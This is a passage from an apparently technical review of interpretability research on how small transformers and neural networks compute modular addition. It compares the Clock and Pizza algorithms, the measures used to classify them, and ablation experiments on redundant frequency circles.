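The second figure does not mean that the network was three-quarters Clock, because the two formulas differ by one factor and each fits the other's output fairly well. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated ideal logits from both formulas and found that each explained 81% of the variance in the other's. In their own trained networks, which showed no sign of the Pizza pattern, the Clock's waves sometimes explained less than the 75% they explain in a Pizza network. The share was 57% in their standard network, even though these waves alone were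 enough to answer every held-out pair correctly. One formula's percentage is therefore informative only when compared with the other's.

Yip and colleagues made that comparison on the complete logits of a constant-attention network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance, and the Pizza formula explained 86%. To explain this result, they used [z]₊ = (z + |z|)/2 to split each neuron's response into a linear half and an absolute-value half. For the logits from the absolute-value half alone, the figures were 99% for the Pizza formula and 85% for the Clock formula, so the network did run the Pizza computation.

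The rest of the explanation is a weaker wave at double the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

to the logits. For opposite numbers, cos(w_k(a−b)) is −1, so the term supports the right answer exactly where the Pizza signal fails. It can also hide the Pizza pattern. The distance factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| is roughly 0.64 + 0.42·cos(w_k(a−b)), so a correction of the right size removes most of its variation and leaves something very like a Clock's output.

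The complete logits of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network still depended strongly on a−b. Yip and colleagues used the same p and the same share of training pairs, but trained for half as many epochs and with a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2. Either difference could explain why Yip and colleagues' network retained more of the correction, though nobody has tested this.

### Two measures for classifying networks

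Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify many networks automatically, so they turned the differences between the two algorithms into two numbers.

The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. For the logit Q(a,b,c) of candidate c and the embeddings E_a and E_b, it is

s = average over (a,b,c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

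Zhong and colleagues averaged s over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect, and s is 1. In the Clock formula, the gradient for a points at the angle w_k(c−b) and the gradient for b at w_k(c−a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs of a and b.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the right answer. It compares the spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference to its spread among all pairs:

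q = (standard deviation among pairs with a−b = d, averaged over d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

The value of q is 0 if the difference between the numbers fully determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and close to 1 if the difference does not affect the logit.

| | Pizza example | Clock example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
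| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When the measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out a Clock. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity near 1.

Both measures have limits. A symmetricity of 33% is well above the 0 of a pure Clock, and random sampling probably doesn't explain the gap. High symmetricity can also result from the architecture alone. Yip and colleagues' version reads the answer at an equals sign. With constant attention, its logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients must be equal whatever the later layers do.

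Distance irrelevance, q, is undefined for a perfect Clock, because the correct logit never varies and q becomes 0 divided by 0. Real networks are imperfect, so their correct logits do vary, and a high q shows only that this variation doesn't follow the distance between the numbers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Clock example, the correct logit varied with a+b, which the formula doesn't predict. They suspect that the final comparison with the candidates is imprecise. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. They describe values up to 0.4 as typical of Pizzas and higher values as typical of Clocks, but they used a cutoff of 0.6 in their experiments.

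In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recalculated both measures in many networks, averaging gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c instead of a random 100. Neither measure always separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity did better, while the two groups' distance irrelevance values overlapped substantially. Networks with ordinary attention had a wide range of values.

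Two kinds of network without attention had the most extreme values. Those that add the two embeddings had high symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and those that concatenate them had the reverse. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect whether neurons respond to a and b with the same phase, and they dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms.

### Varying attention and width

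To find out what selects the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues built networks between the two examples. Each attention head has a matrix M of copying proportions. They replaced it with

M′ = r·M + (1 − r)·J

where J is a matrix of ones and r is the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives constant attention and a rate of 1 gives ordinary attention.

One set of runs had a fixed width (the number of values in each embedding) of 128 and a randomly chosen attention rate. In another, the width also varied, between 32 and 512. The plots include only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs and had circular embeddings.

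Among the remaining networks, low attention rates gave Pizzas and high rates gave Clocks, with a clear transition between them. The attention rate at which Clocks became the usual outcome rose almost linearly with network width.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza to the relative strength of the network's parts. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform, while the linear layers and neurons can carry out the Pizza without this multiplication. A higher attention rate strengthens attention. Greater width strengthens the linear layers and neurons, because the linear layers then handle longer lists of values while each attention proportion remains a single number.

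The explanation is consistent with the direction of both effects, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The number of neurons was always four times the width, and the size of each head was always a quarter of it, so all three grew together. All runs also used the same learning rate and weight decay.

A very wide network can run the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention, so attention does not force a network to become a Clock. Zhong and colleagues extended the trend to a width of 1,024 at an attention rate of 1 and, after several tries, obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Since they needed several tries, we can infer little about how often this happens in networks that wide.

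Networks without attention can also depart from the Pizza pattern. Zhong and colleagues trained simpler networks of this kind. One type added the two embeddings and passed the sum through a single layer of neurons. Another placed the embeddings side by side, so that each neuron could weight a and b separately. This second type generally had very high distance irrelevance, and when a circle was isolated, its logits resembled a Clock's but did not match them. Giving a and b different embeddings but still adding them made little difference.

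These results suggest a slightly different explanation from relative strength. The algorithm a network learns may depend on whether it has to add the embeddings before its first non-linear step. Constant attention forces this addition, apart from a direct connection that carries b's embedding around the attention layer. Ordinary attention and side-by-side inputs don't require it.

The boundary changed little when Zhong and colleagues used the smooth activation function GELU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

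The optimizer seems to have less effect on which algorithm a network learns than on how many neurons carry it out. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of optimizers and other learning rules, and every network that grokked had a distance irrelevance above 0.97. But when they gave each neuron's weight updates the same overall size before the optimizer processed them, the number of neurons effectively in use in the first layer rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Their networks received the two numbers side by side, which already favours high distance irrelevance, so the choice of optimizer might still switch a transformer near the boundary from one algorithm to the other.

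The amount of training matters too. In a run with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern in the logits early in training that gradually disappeared. They plotted only one such run. If the pattern is common, a network whose training stops early could look like a Pizza even though its settings would eventually produce a Clock.

### Networks between the two

Near the boundary, both measures take intermediate values. Zhong and colleagues infer that some networks may be hybrids, in which some circles run the Clock and others run the Pizza. In such a network, both mechanisms would contribute to every logit, and neither formula would fit all the key frequencies.

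They did not reverse-engineer a hybrid, and an intermediate score has other possible causes. A Pizza with a partial correction at the doubled frequency would depend only weakly on a−b. A Clock whose imperfections happen to vary with a−b would also score lower than usual on distance irrelevance.

The two computations can also mix within a single frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found neurons in ordinary-attention transformers that respond to a sum of two signals with the same frequency. One signal is a wave in a plus a wave in b, as in the Pizza. The other is a wave in a+b, which requires multiplication. Only a few neurons responded strongly to the second signal, so the researchers conclude that attention multiplies only weakly. Sorting such a network's circles into Clocks and Pizzas would misdescribe it.

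### What the circularity filter leaves out

The clear boundary comes from the minority of networks whose embeddings Zhong and colleagues counted as circular. These made up 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The others also solved the task perfectly, but their embeddings formed lines, three-dimensional curves or other shapes. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks to later work.

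Their filter uses the first four principal components of the embedding, the directions along which the numbers' embeddings differ most. The positions of the 59 numbers along each direction can be written as a sum of waves. Circularity is the strongest wave's share, averaged over the four directions, and a network passes at 99.5% or more. This threshold is so strict that even if three directions are perfect waves, the network fails when more than 2% of the fourth lies outside its strongest wave.

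The sweep therefore supports the claim that attention rate and width largely determine whether the logits look like a Clock's or a Pizza's, but only among accurate networks with nearly perfect circles. It does not show that most transformers at a given setting learn one of the two algorithms. The pattern was noisier when Zhong and colleagues plotted all the accurate one-layer networks.

The filter could also distort the proportions. Zhong and colleagues report that non-circular networks appeared at low attention rates, where they also found the Pizzas. If the share of discarded networks changes with the attention rate, the filtered plot can't show how common each algorithm is at each rate. The problem is worse for deeper transformers, where the filter removes about nine networks in ten.

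A network can fail the filter even if it runs a familiar algorithm, the Clock or the Pizza, on two perfect circles. Principal component analysis separates circles by their size, so if two circles with different frequencies are the same size, each component can be a mixture of both waves.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trace many of the odd, non-circular shapes to plots whose components come from different frequencies. They also examined the first-layer neurons of transformers with one to four layers, at attention rates of 0 and 1. Over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, a wave in a plus a wave in b described these neurons well. Many non-circular networks may therefore use the same ingredients as the circular ones. This result does not show how the non-circular networks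 combine those ingredients, or whether the two measures would place them on the same side of the boundary as the circular ones.

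## Whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms

Networks that run the Clock and networks that run the Pizza give the same answers, so anyone who says that they run different algorithms has to compare something other than answers. Two networks might count as running the same algorithm if they:

- produce the same logits on all inputs
- have the same intermediate representations, meaning the values inside the network between input and output
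- follow the same abstract plan.

Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on logits to distinguish Clock from Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare representations, McCracken and colleagues compare plans, and both groups conclude that the networks are alike. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which standard to use.

The same difficulty exists for ordinary programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks use division with remainder. One division can replace several subtractions, yet most mathematicians call both methods the Euclidean algorithm. Blass and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on why one is asking. A difference in running time matters to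 someone running the program, but perhaps not to someone using the idea in a proof.

### Comparing the logits

Two networks can be compared by whether the same formula fits the logits of both, whatever their key frequencies. Requiring identical logits would be too strict, because even two Clock networks have different logits if their key frequencies differ. The two published examples differ even by the looser standard, because the right answer's logit depends strongly on the distance between a and b only in the Pizza example.

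The looser standard can also group networks oddly. Yip and colleagues' constant-attention network ran the Pizza computation, but the Clock formula fitted its complete logits better, so different computations can produce similar logits.

### Simple neurons, discs and tori

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its input, before the neuron replaces negative values with zero, is a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency:

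N(a,b) = cos(w_k a + s) + cos(w_k b + t)

The neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(w_k c + s + t), as in the known solution for squaring neurons.

To test this description, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with the best-fitting waves. In networks without attention, doing this in every layer still gave 100% test accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, simple neurons sufficed only in the first layer, because later layers also contained waves in a+b. Neurons in narrower networks often had additional, weaker waves at other frequencies, but these became rarer as width increased. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency during training.

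Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the shifts determine the shape of the representation. If s = t in every neuron, the input can be rewritten as

N(a,b) = cos s · (cos w_k a + cos w_k b) − sin s · (sin w_k a + sin w_k b)

All neurons of that frequency then receive weighted sums of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the point obtained by adding the two points on the circle. Over all pairs (a, b), the resulting points fill a disc, and halving their coordinates gives the midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses.

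If s and t are unrelated, the neurons' inputs depend on four numbers rather than two: the cosine and sine for a, and the cosine and sine for b. Over all pairs of a and b, these four numbers form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc.

The ideal Clock fits neither case. Its neurons would receive the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b), which form a circle, and a wave in a plus a wave in b cannot equal a wave in a+b. The theorem rules out the ideal Clock only because it assumes simple neurons, and experiments are needed to test whether trained networks meet this assumption.

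Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as their Pizza and Clock examples. In each, they calculated the principal components of the inputs to one group of neurons with the same frequency. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the inputs formed the same disc when plotted. In both networks, the neurons' combined output was also strongest when a was close to b, a pattern previously associated with the Pizza. In a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

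### Results across hundreds of networks

The researchers then trained many networks of four kinds. The paper's appendix gives 703 networks of each kind, though the main text can be read as 703 in total. For each neuron, the researchers recorded which pair (a, b) produced the strongest response. A simple neuron with equal shifts responds most strongly when a = b.

They compared the kinds of network with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. They also used it to compare the networks on the two older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

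| Networks compared | Pair with the strongest response | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

In the first column of distances, the two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than the two kinds of network without attention are. In gradient symmetricity, however, the transformers are more than half as far apart as the two extremes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the transformers are very close "under all metrics", but their table does not support this. They attribute the wide range among networks with ordinary attention to how well the frequencies work together and how far the neurons' shifts depart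 from s = t.

The paper's topological test detects holes in the representations. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed void. In 100 networks of each design, the first layer usually formed a disc in transformers with constant or ordinary attention and in networks that add the embeddings. Networks with side-by-side embeddings formed a torus. In later layers, all four designs tended towards a circle, which represents the answer. This supports the claim that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same shape, although a test for holes would miss a small contribution from multiplication.

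### The neuron layer as numerical integration

According to Yip and colleagues, earlier work had computed the neurons' outputs for every possible input to confirm that they double the midpoint's angle. This check shows what the neurons do, but not how their weights do it. Yip and colleagues explain the weights by describing the neurons' computation as an integral, with each neuron acting as one rectangle under a curve.

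They also used this account to bound the error without running the network on any inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the positions and widths of the rectangles are enough to calculate how far their total area could be from the true integral. For the four key frequencies of their main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. The bound is loose, since the actual errors were less than a tenth as large, but it holds for every pair and candidate, and the time to calculate it grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

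The same integral shows what happens when a neuron's two shifts differ. For neurons with a fixed difference s − t and evenly spread values of s + t, the result is

logit(c) ∝ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2 + (s−t)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

When s = t, this is the Pizza formula, whose signal vanishes for opposite numbers. Any other fixed difference between s and t gives a version of Pizza whose signal vanishes at a different distance between a and b. If a network contains all differences in equal proportion, these gaps average out, and the first factor becomes 2/π, or about 0.64, for every pair. This leaves the Clock formula, although the network has no separate step that multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b.

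*Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that if the two shifts are independent and uniformly distributed, a network of such neurons adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this arrangement in trained two-layer networks, where the input shifts are independent and uniform and each output shift equals their sum.

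This helps explain why networks with side-by-side embeddings had Clock-like logits in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. It also makes logits weaker evidence of an algorithm's steps, since a torus of simple neurons can produce the Clock's logits without performing the Clock's multiplication.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues look for a more abstract sense in which Clock and Pizza are the same. They base their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers that share no factors. For example, a clock face has 12 hours, and 12 = 3 × 4. The answer to 2 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves no remainder when divided by 4, so it must be 4, 8 or 12. Only 8 is in both sets. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced sets cosets.

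Each of these sets matches the peaks of a wave. With k = 4, the wave cos(w_k(8−c)) equals 1 at 2, 5, 8 and 11, and −0.5 at every other hour. With k = 3, it equals 1 at 4, 8 and 12, and 0 or −1 elsewhere. The sum of the two waves is 2 at 8, the right answer, and at most 1 at any other hour.

A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way. On a dial with 13 hours, the wave with k = 4 takes a different value at each step away from 8:

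| Hours | Steps of 3 from 8 | Value of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 and 12 | 3 | 0.12 |
| the other six | 4 to 6 | negative |

McCracken and colleagues call the seven hours with positive values an approximate coset. These hours are close to 8 when one moves around the dial in steps of 3, but unlike the members of an exact coset, they are not interchangeable.

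In the proposed algorithm, the network uses each of a few frequencies to favour an approximate coset that contains the answer, then adds the results. The answer stands out because it lies near the centre of all of these cosets. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Both published networks fit this description. In the Pizza example, neurons with k = 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers 4 places away, because 59/15 is close to 4. Groups of neurons in the Clock example similarly favour approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out the plan. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

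### The case for keeping the distinction

The shared disc does not explain why the published networks behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the Pizza example's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b, while the Clock example's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

A rough calculation shows that unequal shifts are unlikely to account for this. Suppose the neurons of one frequency are simple, equally strong and evenly spread in phase. If a disc explains 99% of the variance in their inputs, most of their shifts must be nearly equal. In the integral, the signal for opposite numbers is then at most about 10% of the signal for equal numbers. So something else must support the right answer for opposite numbers in the Clock example. It could be the remaining 1% of the variance, which matters most where the disc gives little information,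 or a path that bypasses the neurons. Two networks can thus share 99% of a representation and still handle the hardest inputs differently.

A plan can also be so broad that it fits almost any solution. Every wave is positive on some run of equally spaced steps, so every simple neuron responds on an approximate coset by definition. The definition of an approximate coset even allows a run that includes every number. McCracken and colleagues say their proof is simple because this definition is powerful. The substantial finding is that trained neurons are close to simple, and the approximate cosets follow from that.

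The frequencies that networks learn do not test the plan well either, because McCracken and colleagues count opposite results as support for their account. With a modulus of 66, networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets disproportionately often, which they call strong evidence. With a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13, they found no such tendency across 100,000 runs, and they count this as support because it suggests that networks treat prime and composite moduli alike.

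*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of a unifying description that could have failed. It examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons had a dominant frequency. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and replacing each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition modulo 112. After this relabelling, 496 neurons had more than 85% of their wave content at one frequency. If the network had solved the task in an unrelated way, its neurons would probably still have lacked dominant frequencies. Nguyen still describes Clock and Pizza as different solutions, but notes that McCracken and colleagues place them in one framework.

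Sameness can also be a matter of degree. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. They made 100 networks from each procedure and scored the similarity of the networks' representations from 0 to 1, based on how well each network's representations could be converted linearly into the other's. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. By this standard, a torus and a disc are related but not equivalent, because the torus can be converted into the disc but the disc doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the torus.

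### What experiments can settle

Whether neurons are simple and whether their shifts are equal are empirical questions. There is strong evidence that first-layer neurons are close to simple in the networks studied so far, including the neurons examined in the original Clock example. It is less clear whether the results on shifts apply to all the networks in the original sweep of attention rates and widths, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their new transformers with far lower weight decay than Zhong and colleagues did, and with different values for constant and ordinary attention.

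An experiment could also test what makes the Clock example's logits even. The experimenter would remove everything except the disc from the inputs to the network's neurons and run the rest of the network unchanged. If the logits then depended on the distance between a and b, the small part that was removed would be responsible for the Clock-like behaviour. If they stayed even, the cause would be elsewhere in the network.

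Such experiments cannot show whether a disc and a torus belong to one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. But that map consists of the addition formulas from trigonometry, which are also the second step of the Clock. The ideal Clock, which they say does not occur naturally in practice, would therefore count as another version of the same algorithm.

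Where to draw the boundary is also partly a matter of definition. Blass and colleagues describe chains of programs in which each differs trivially from the next, although the first and last seem to be different algorithms. An experimenter can create a similar chain by changing the attention rate from 0 to 1 in arbitrarily small steps. Measurements can show where the logits change fastest along the way, but not how large a change makes a new algorithm.

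The useful standard depends on the task. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, a researcher needs to know whether its margins shrink for opposite numbers, so the distinction between Clock-like and Pizza-like logits matters. To find the relevant neurons in a new network, a researcher may only need to look for simple neurons and group them by frequency.

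## Several copies at once: spare parts or complements

Sorting a network's neurons by frequency usually gives several groups. Each group runs the same procedure on its own circle, and the network adds up their scores. The groups may be spare copies, any one of which would be enough, or each may be needed where the others fall short. Deleting groups can show which is true, but only if the experimenter deletes them together as well as one at a time.

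### Deleting mechanisms singly and together

Two mechanisms are redundant if the network can lose either one and behave as before, because the other performs the same function. They are complementary if each fails on some inputs that the other handles correctly. A mechanism is idle if it is present in the weights but has no effect on the outputs.

| Mechanisms A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both |
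|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | no change | no change | failure |
| Complementary | errors on some inputs | errors on other inputs | failure |
| A works, B is idle | failure | no change | failure |
| Both idle | no change | no change | no change |

Suppose mechanisms A and B are each sufficient for the network to do its task. An experimenter who deletes A, restores it, and then deletes B sees no change either time, so both mechanisms look idle. Only deleting both at once shows that the network needs at least one of them. Testing every combination of deletions is manageable with five mechanisms, which have 31 combinations, but not with 512 neurons, which have about 10¹⁵⁴.

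A quicker test is to keep one mechanism and delete all the others. If the network still works, that mechanism is sufficient on its own, which deleting mechanisms one at a time cannot show. If the network fails, the mechanism may still be an important complement to the others.

Experimenters can also start with every copy switched off and turn them on one at a time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) applies this test to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. Each head the researchers switched on lowered the loss, even when the strongest head stayed off throughout. The heads did the same kind of work, but their effects added up, so the weaker heads contributed too.

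Whether a mechanism looks redundant can therefore depend on the metric. If a mechanism only widens the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, removing it raises the loss but leaves accuracy unchanged.

### What a second frequency adds

The parallel frequencies in modular addition are an example of this. For p = 11, there are five frequencies. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals score 0.84, so the margin is 0.16. Doubling the strength of that frequency doubles the margin to 0.32. If the network instead adds frequency 3, with both at strength 1, the right answer scores 2. The same rivals score −0.14 on frequency 3, for a total of 0.70, and no other wrong answer scores higher. The margin is therefore 1.30, about four times the margin from doubling.

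In exact arithmetic, either frequency alone gets every sum right, so the two are redundant if we measure only accuracy. But deleting either one cuts the margin from 1.30 to 0.16. Trained networks compute their logits with small errors, and an error of 0.1 in each of two logits can change the answer when the margin is 0.16, but not when it is 1.30. A trained network can therefore need both frequencies to get every sum right, which makes them complements.

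The choice of the second frequency matters too. Frequency 4 also gives 1.30 when paired with frequency 1, but frequencies 2 and 5 give only 0.74. In those weaker pairs, one frequency is double the other (5 doubled is 10, which gives the same circle as 1), and some wrong answers score fairly well on both circles. McCracken and colleagues found such pairs less often than others in trained networks. Across 100,000 runs with a modulus of 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4.

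### How many frequencies are enough

The table continues the example for p = 11, with every frequency at strength 1 except in the second row. For three frequencies, it shows the best set that contains 1 and 3.

| Frequencies | Total strength | Margin | Margin per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1, at double strength | 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 3 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
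| any four | 4 | 3.54 | 0.89 |
| all five | 5 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

No combination of frequencies can give a margin above 1.10 per unit of strength. Each cosine sums to zero over the 11 candidates and equals 1 at the right answer, so its values at the ten wrong answers add up to −1 and average −0.1. The highest wrong score is at least this average, which limits the margin to 1 + 0.1 = 1.10. When all five frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer scores exactly −0.1 per unit of strength, and the margin reaches this limit.

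An earlier result for trained weights is more general than this simple count. McCracken and colleagues credit Morwani, Edelman and colleagues with proving in 2024 that the largest-margin solution in networks with one hidden layer uses every frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives a similar theorem for sums of several numbers. Its example network, which had 2,944 neurons and added four numbers modulo 47, used all 23 frequencies.

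Far fewer are enough for a reasonable margin. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of m equally strong cosines whose frequencies are chosen at random. For a modulus n, they show that every wrong answer scores more than δm below the right one, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = ½, this reduces to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n ≈ 4.7, so five random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.78. With nine, the chance is at least 99%. The main network of Nanda and colleagues had five frequencies.

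The theorem is only approximate. Its proof replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which can overstate a gap by a factor of up to 2.5, and a later step counts some failures more than once, which causes an error in the opposite direction. The evidence from training is more convincing, since the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus in networks trained on moduli from below ten to several thousand.

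There is no strict minimum number of frequencies either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a wide enough network can add correctly with any list of frequencies, even a single one. McCracken and colleagues found networks that had learned a single frequency, but rarely and only at extreme training settings. One transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs had just two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and a test loss of about 6·10⁻⁷. With two equal cosines at those frequencies, a candidate three places from the right answer would score 1.85, compared with 2 for the right answer. But the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in that network's logits, so something else probably helped to separate the candidates.

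It is unclear why some networks use all the frequencies and others only a few. Two-layer networks that receive the numbers directly, without an embedding, tend to use all of them, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that each frequency appears about equally often. When McCracken and colleagues added either a trainable embedding or another hidden layer, the networks used only a handful of frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, also used only a few.

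McCracken and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possible explanation comes from the penalty in Theorem D.4 of Varma and colleagues. With two layers of weights, the penalty on a frequency grows in proportion to its strength, as in the table. With more layers, it grows more slowly than the strength, so a few strong frequencies can have a smaller total penalty than many weak ones.

### Which frequencies survive

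Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how a network ends up with its particular few frequencies. Their networks placed the two embeddings side by side and passed them through two layers of 100 neurons. The random starting embedding contained every frequency to some extent, but usually only three to five remained after training.

Frequencies that started strong were more likely to survive. Over ten starting embeddings with 50 runs each, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. To test whether strength was the cause, Ding and colleagues changed the strength of only one frequency in the starting embedding. It nearly always survived when they made it much stronger than average, and rarely when they made it much weaker. Early growth also mattered. A simple classifier that used initial strength and growth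 in the first few steps predicted survival with 84% accuracy.

More circles survived when the embedding was larger, and fewer when weight decay was stronger. Ding and colleagues call the additional circles "algorithm redundancy" and suggest that they could make a network more robust. But in their deletion experiment, the network could not do the task with only one circle, its loss was still high with two, and its loss came close to zero with three. So the circles were complements up to three. A fourth or fifth could be redundant, but we can't tell from the number of circles alone.

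In another experiment, Ding and colleagues started with two strong frequencies and made all the others almost zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived frequencies that had started near zero. They don't explain why. Two circles may have given too small a margin, in which case a network could lower its loss by growing a third.

### Isolating circles in the Pizza network

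Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test on their two published transformers for p = 59. They replaced the embedding with a version that kept only its largest principal components, two for each circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call this circle isolation.

With three circles, the Clock example still answered every pair correctly. The Pizza example answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because each circle fails for its own opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues describe the circles as an ensemble that corrects its members' errors.

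Besides letting one circle answer pairs that the others miss, adding the logits probably gives the right answer on some pairs that no circle gets right alone, because each circle rules out different wrong candidates. On one circle with 59 numbers, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores at least 99.4% as much as the right one, so a small error can put the wrong answer first. If each of the three circles answered a third of the pairs correctly and their successes were unrelated, at least one would be right on about 70% of pairs, well short of 91.4%.

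### The accompanying circles

The Pizza example contained three more circles, one for each main circle, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each number's angle on the accompanying circle is twice its angle on the main circle, so two numbers that are opposite each other on the main circle are at the same point on the accompanying one.

If the main circle has frequency w_k, doubling every angle in its midpoint formula gives the midpoint on the accompanying circle:

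s = cos(w_k(a−b)) · (cos(w_k(a+b)), sin(w_k(a+b)))

The midpoint already lies along the angle of the full sum, so the network has no angle to double and needs no absolute values. It compares s with each candidate's position on the main circle and reverses the sign:

logit(c) = −(cos(w_k c), sin(w_k c)) · s = −cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

On a clock face with k = 1, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite, so the main circle gives no information about their sum. On the accompanying circle, both lie at 60°. Reversing the sign turns this into 240°, which is 8 o'clock, the right answer. The pair 2 and 8 is indistinguishable from 1 and 7 on the main circle, but on the accompanying circle both numbers lie at 120°, and the reversed angle is 300°, or 10 o'clock.

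The next table compares the signal for the right answer on the two circles. A negative value means the circle supports wrong answers. The last column adds the accompanying signal at half strength.

| Angle between a and b on the main circle | Main | Accompanying | Main plus half of accompanying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
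| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The accompanying circle is strongest where the main circle fails, and it does harm only where the main circle has more signal than it needs. At half strength, it keeps the combined signal at 0.5 or above for every pair. Yip and colleagues found the same correction in their constant-attention network.

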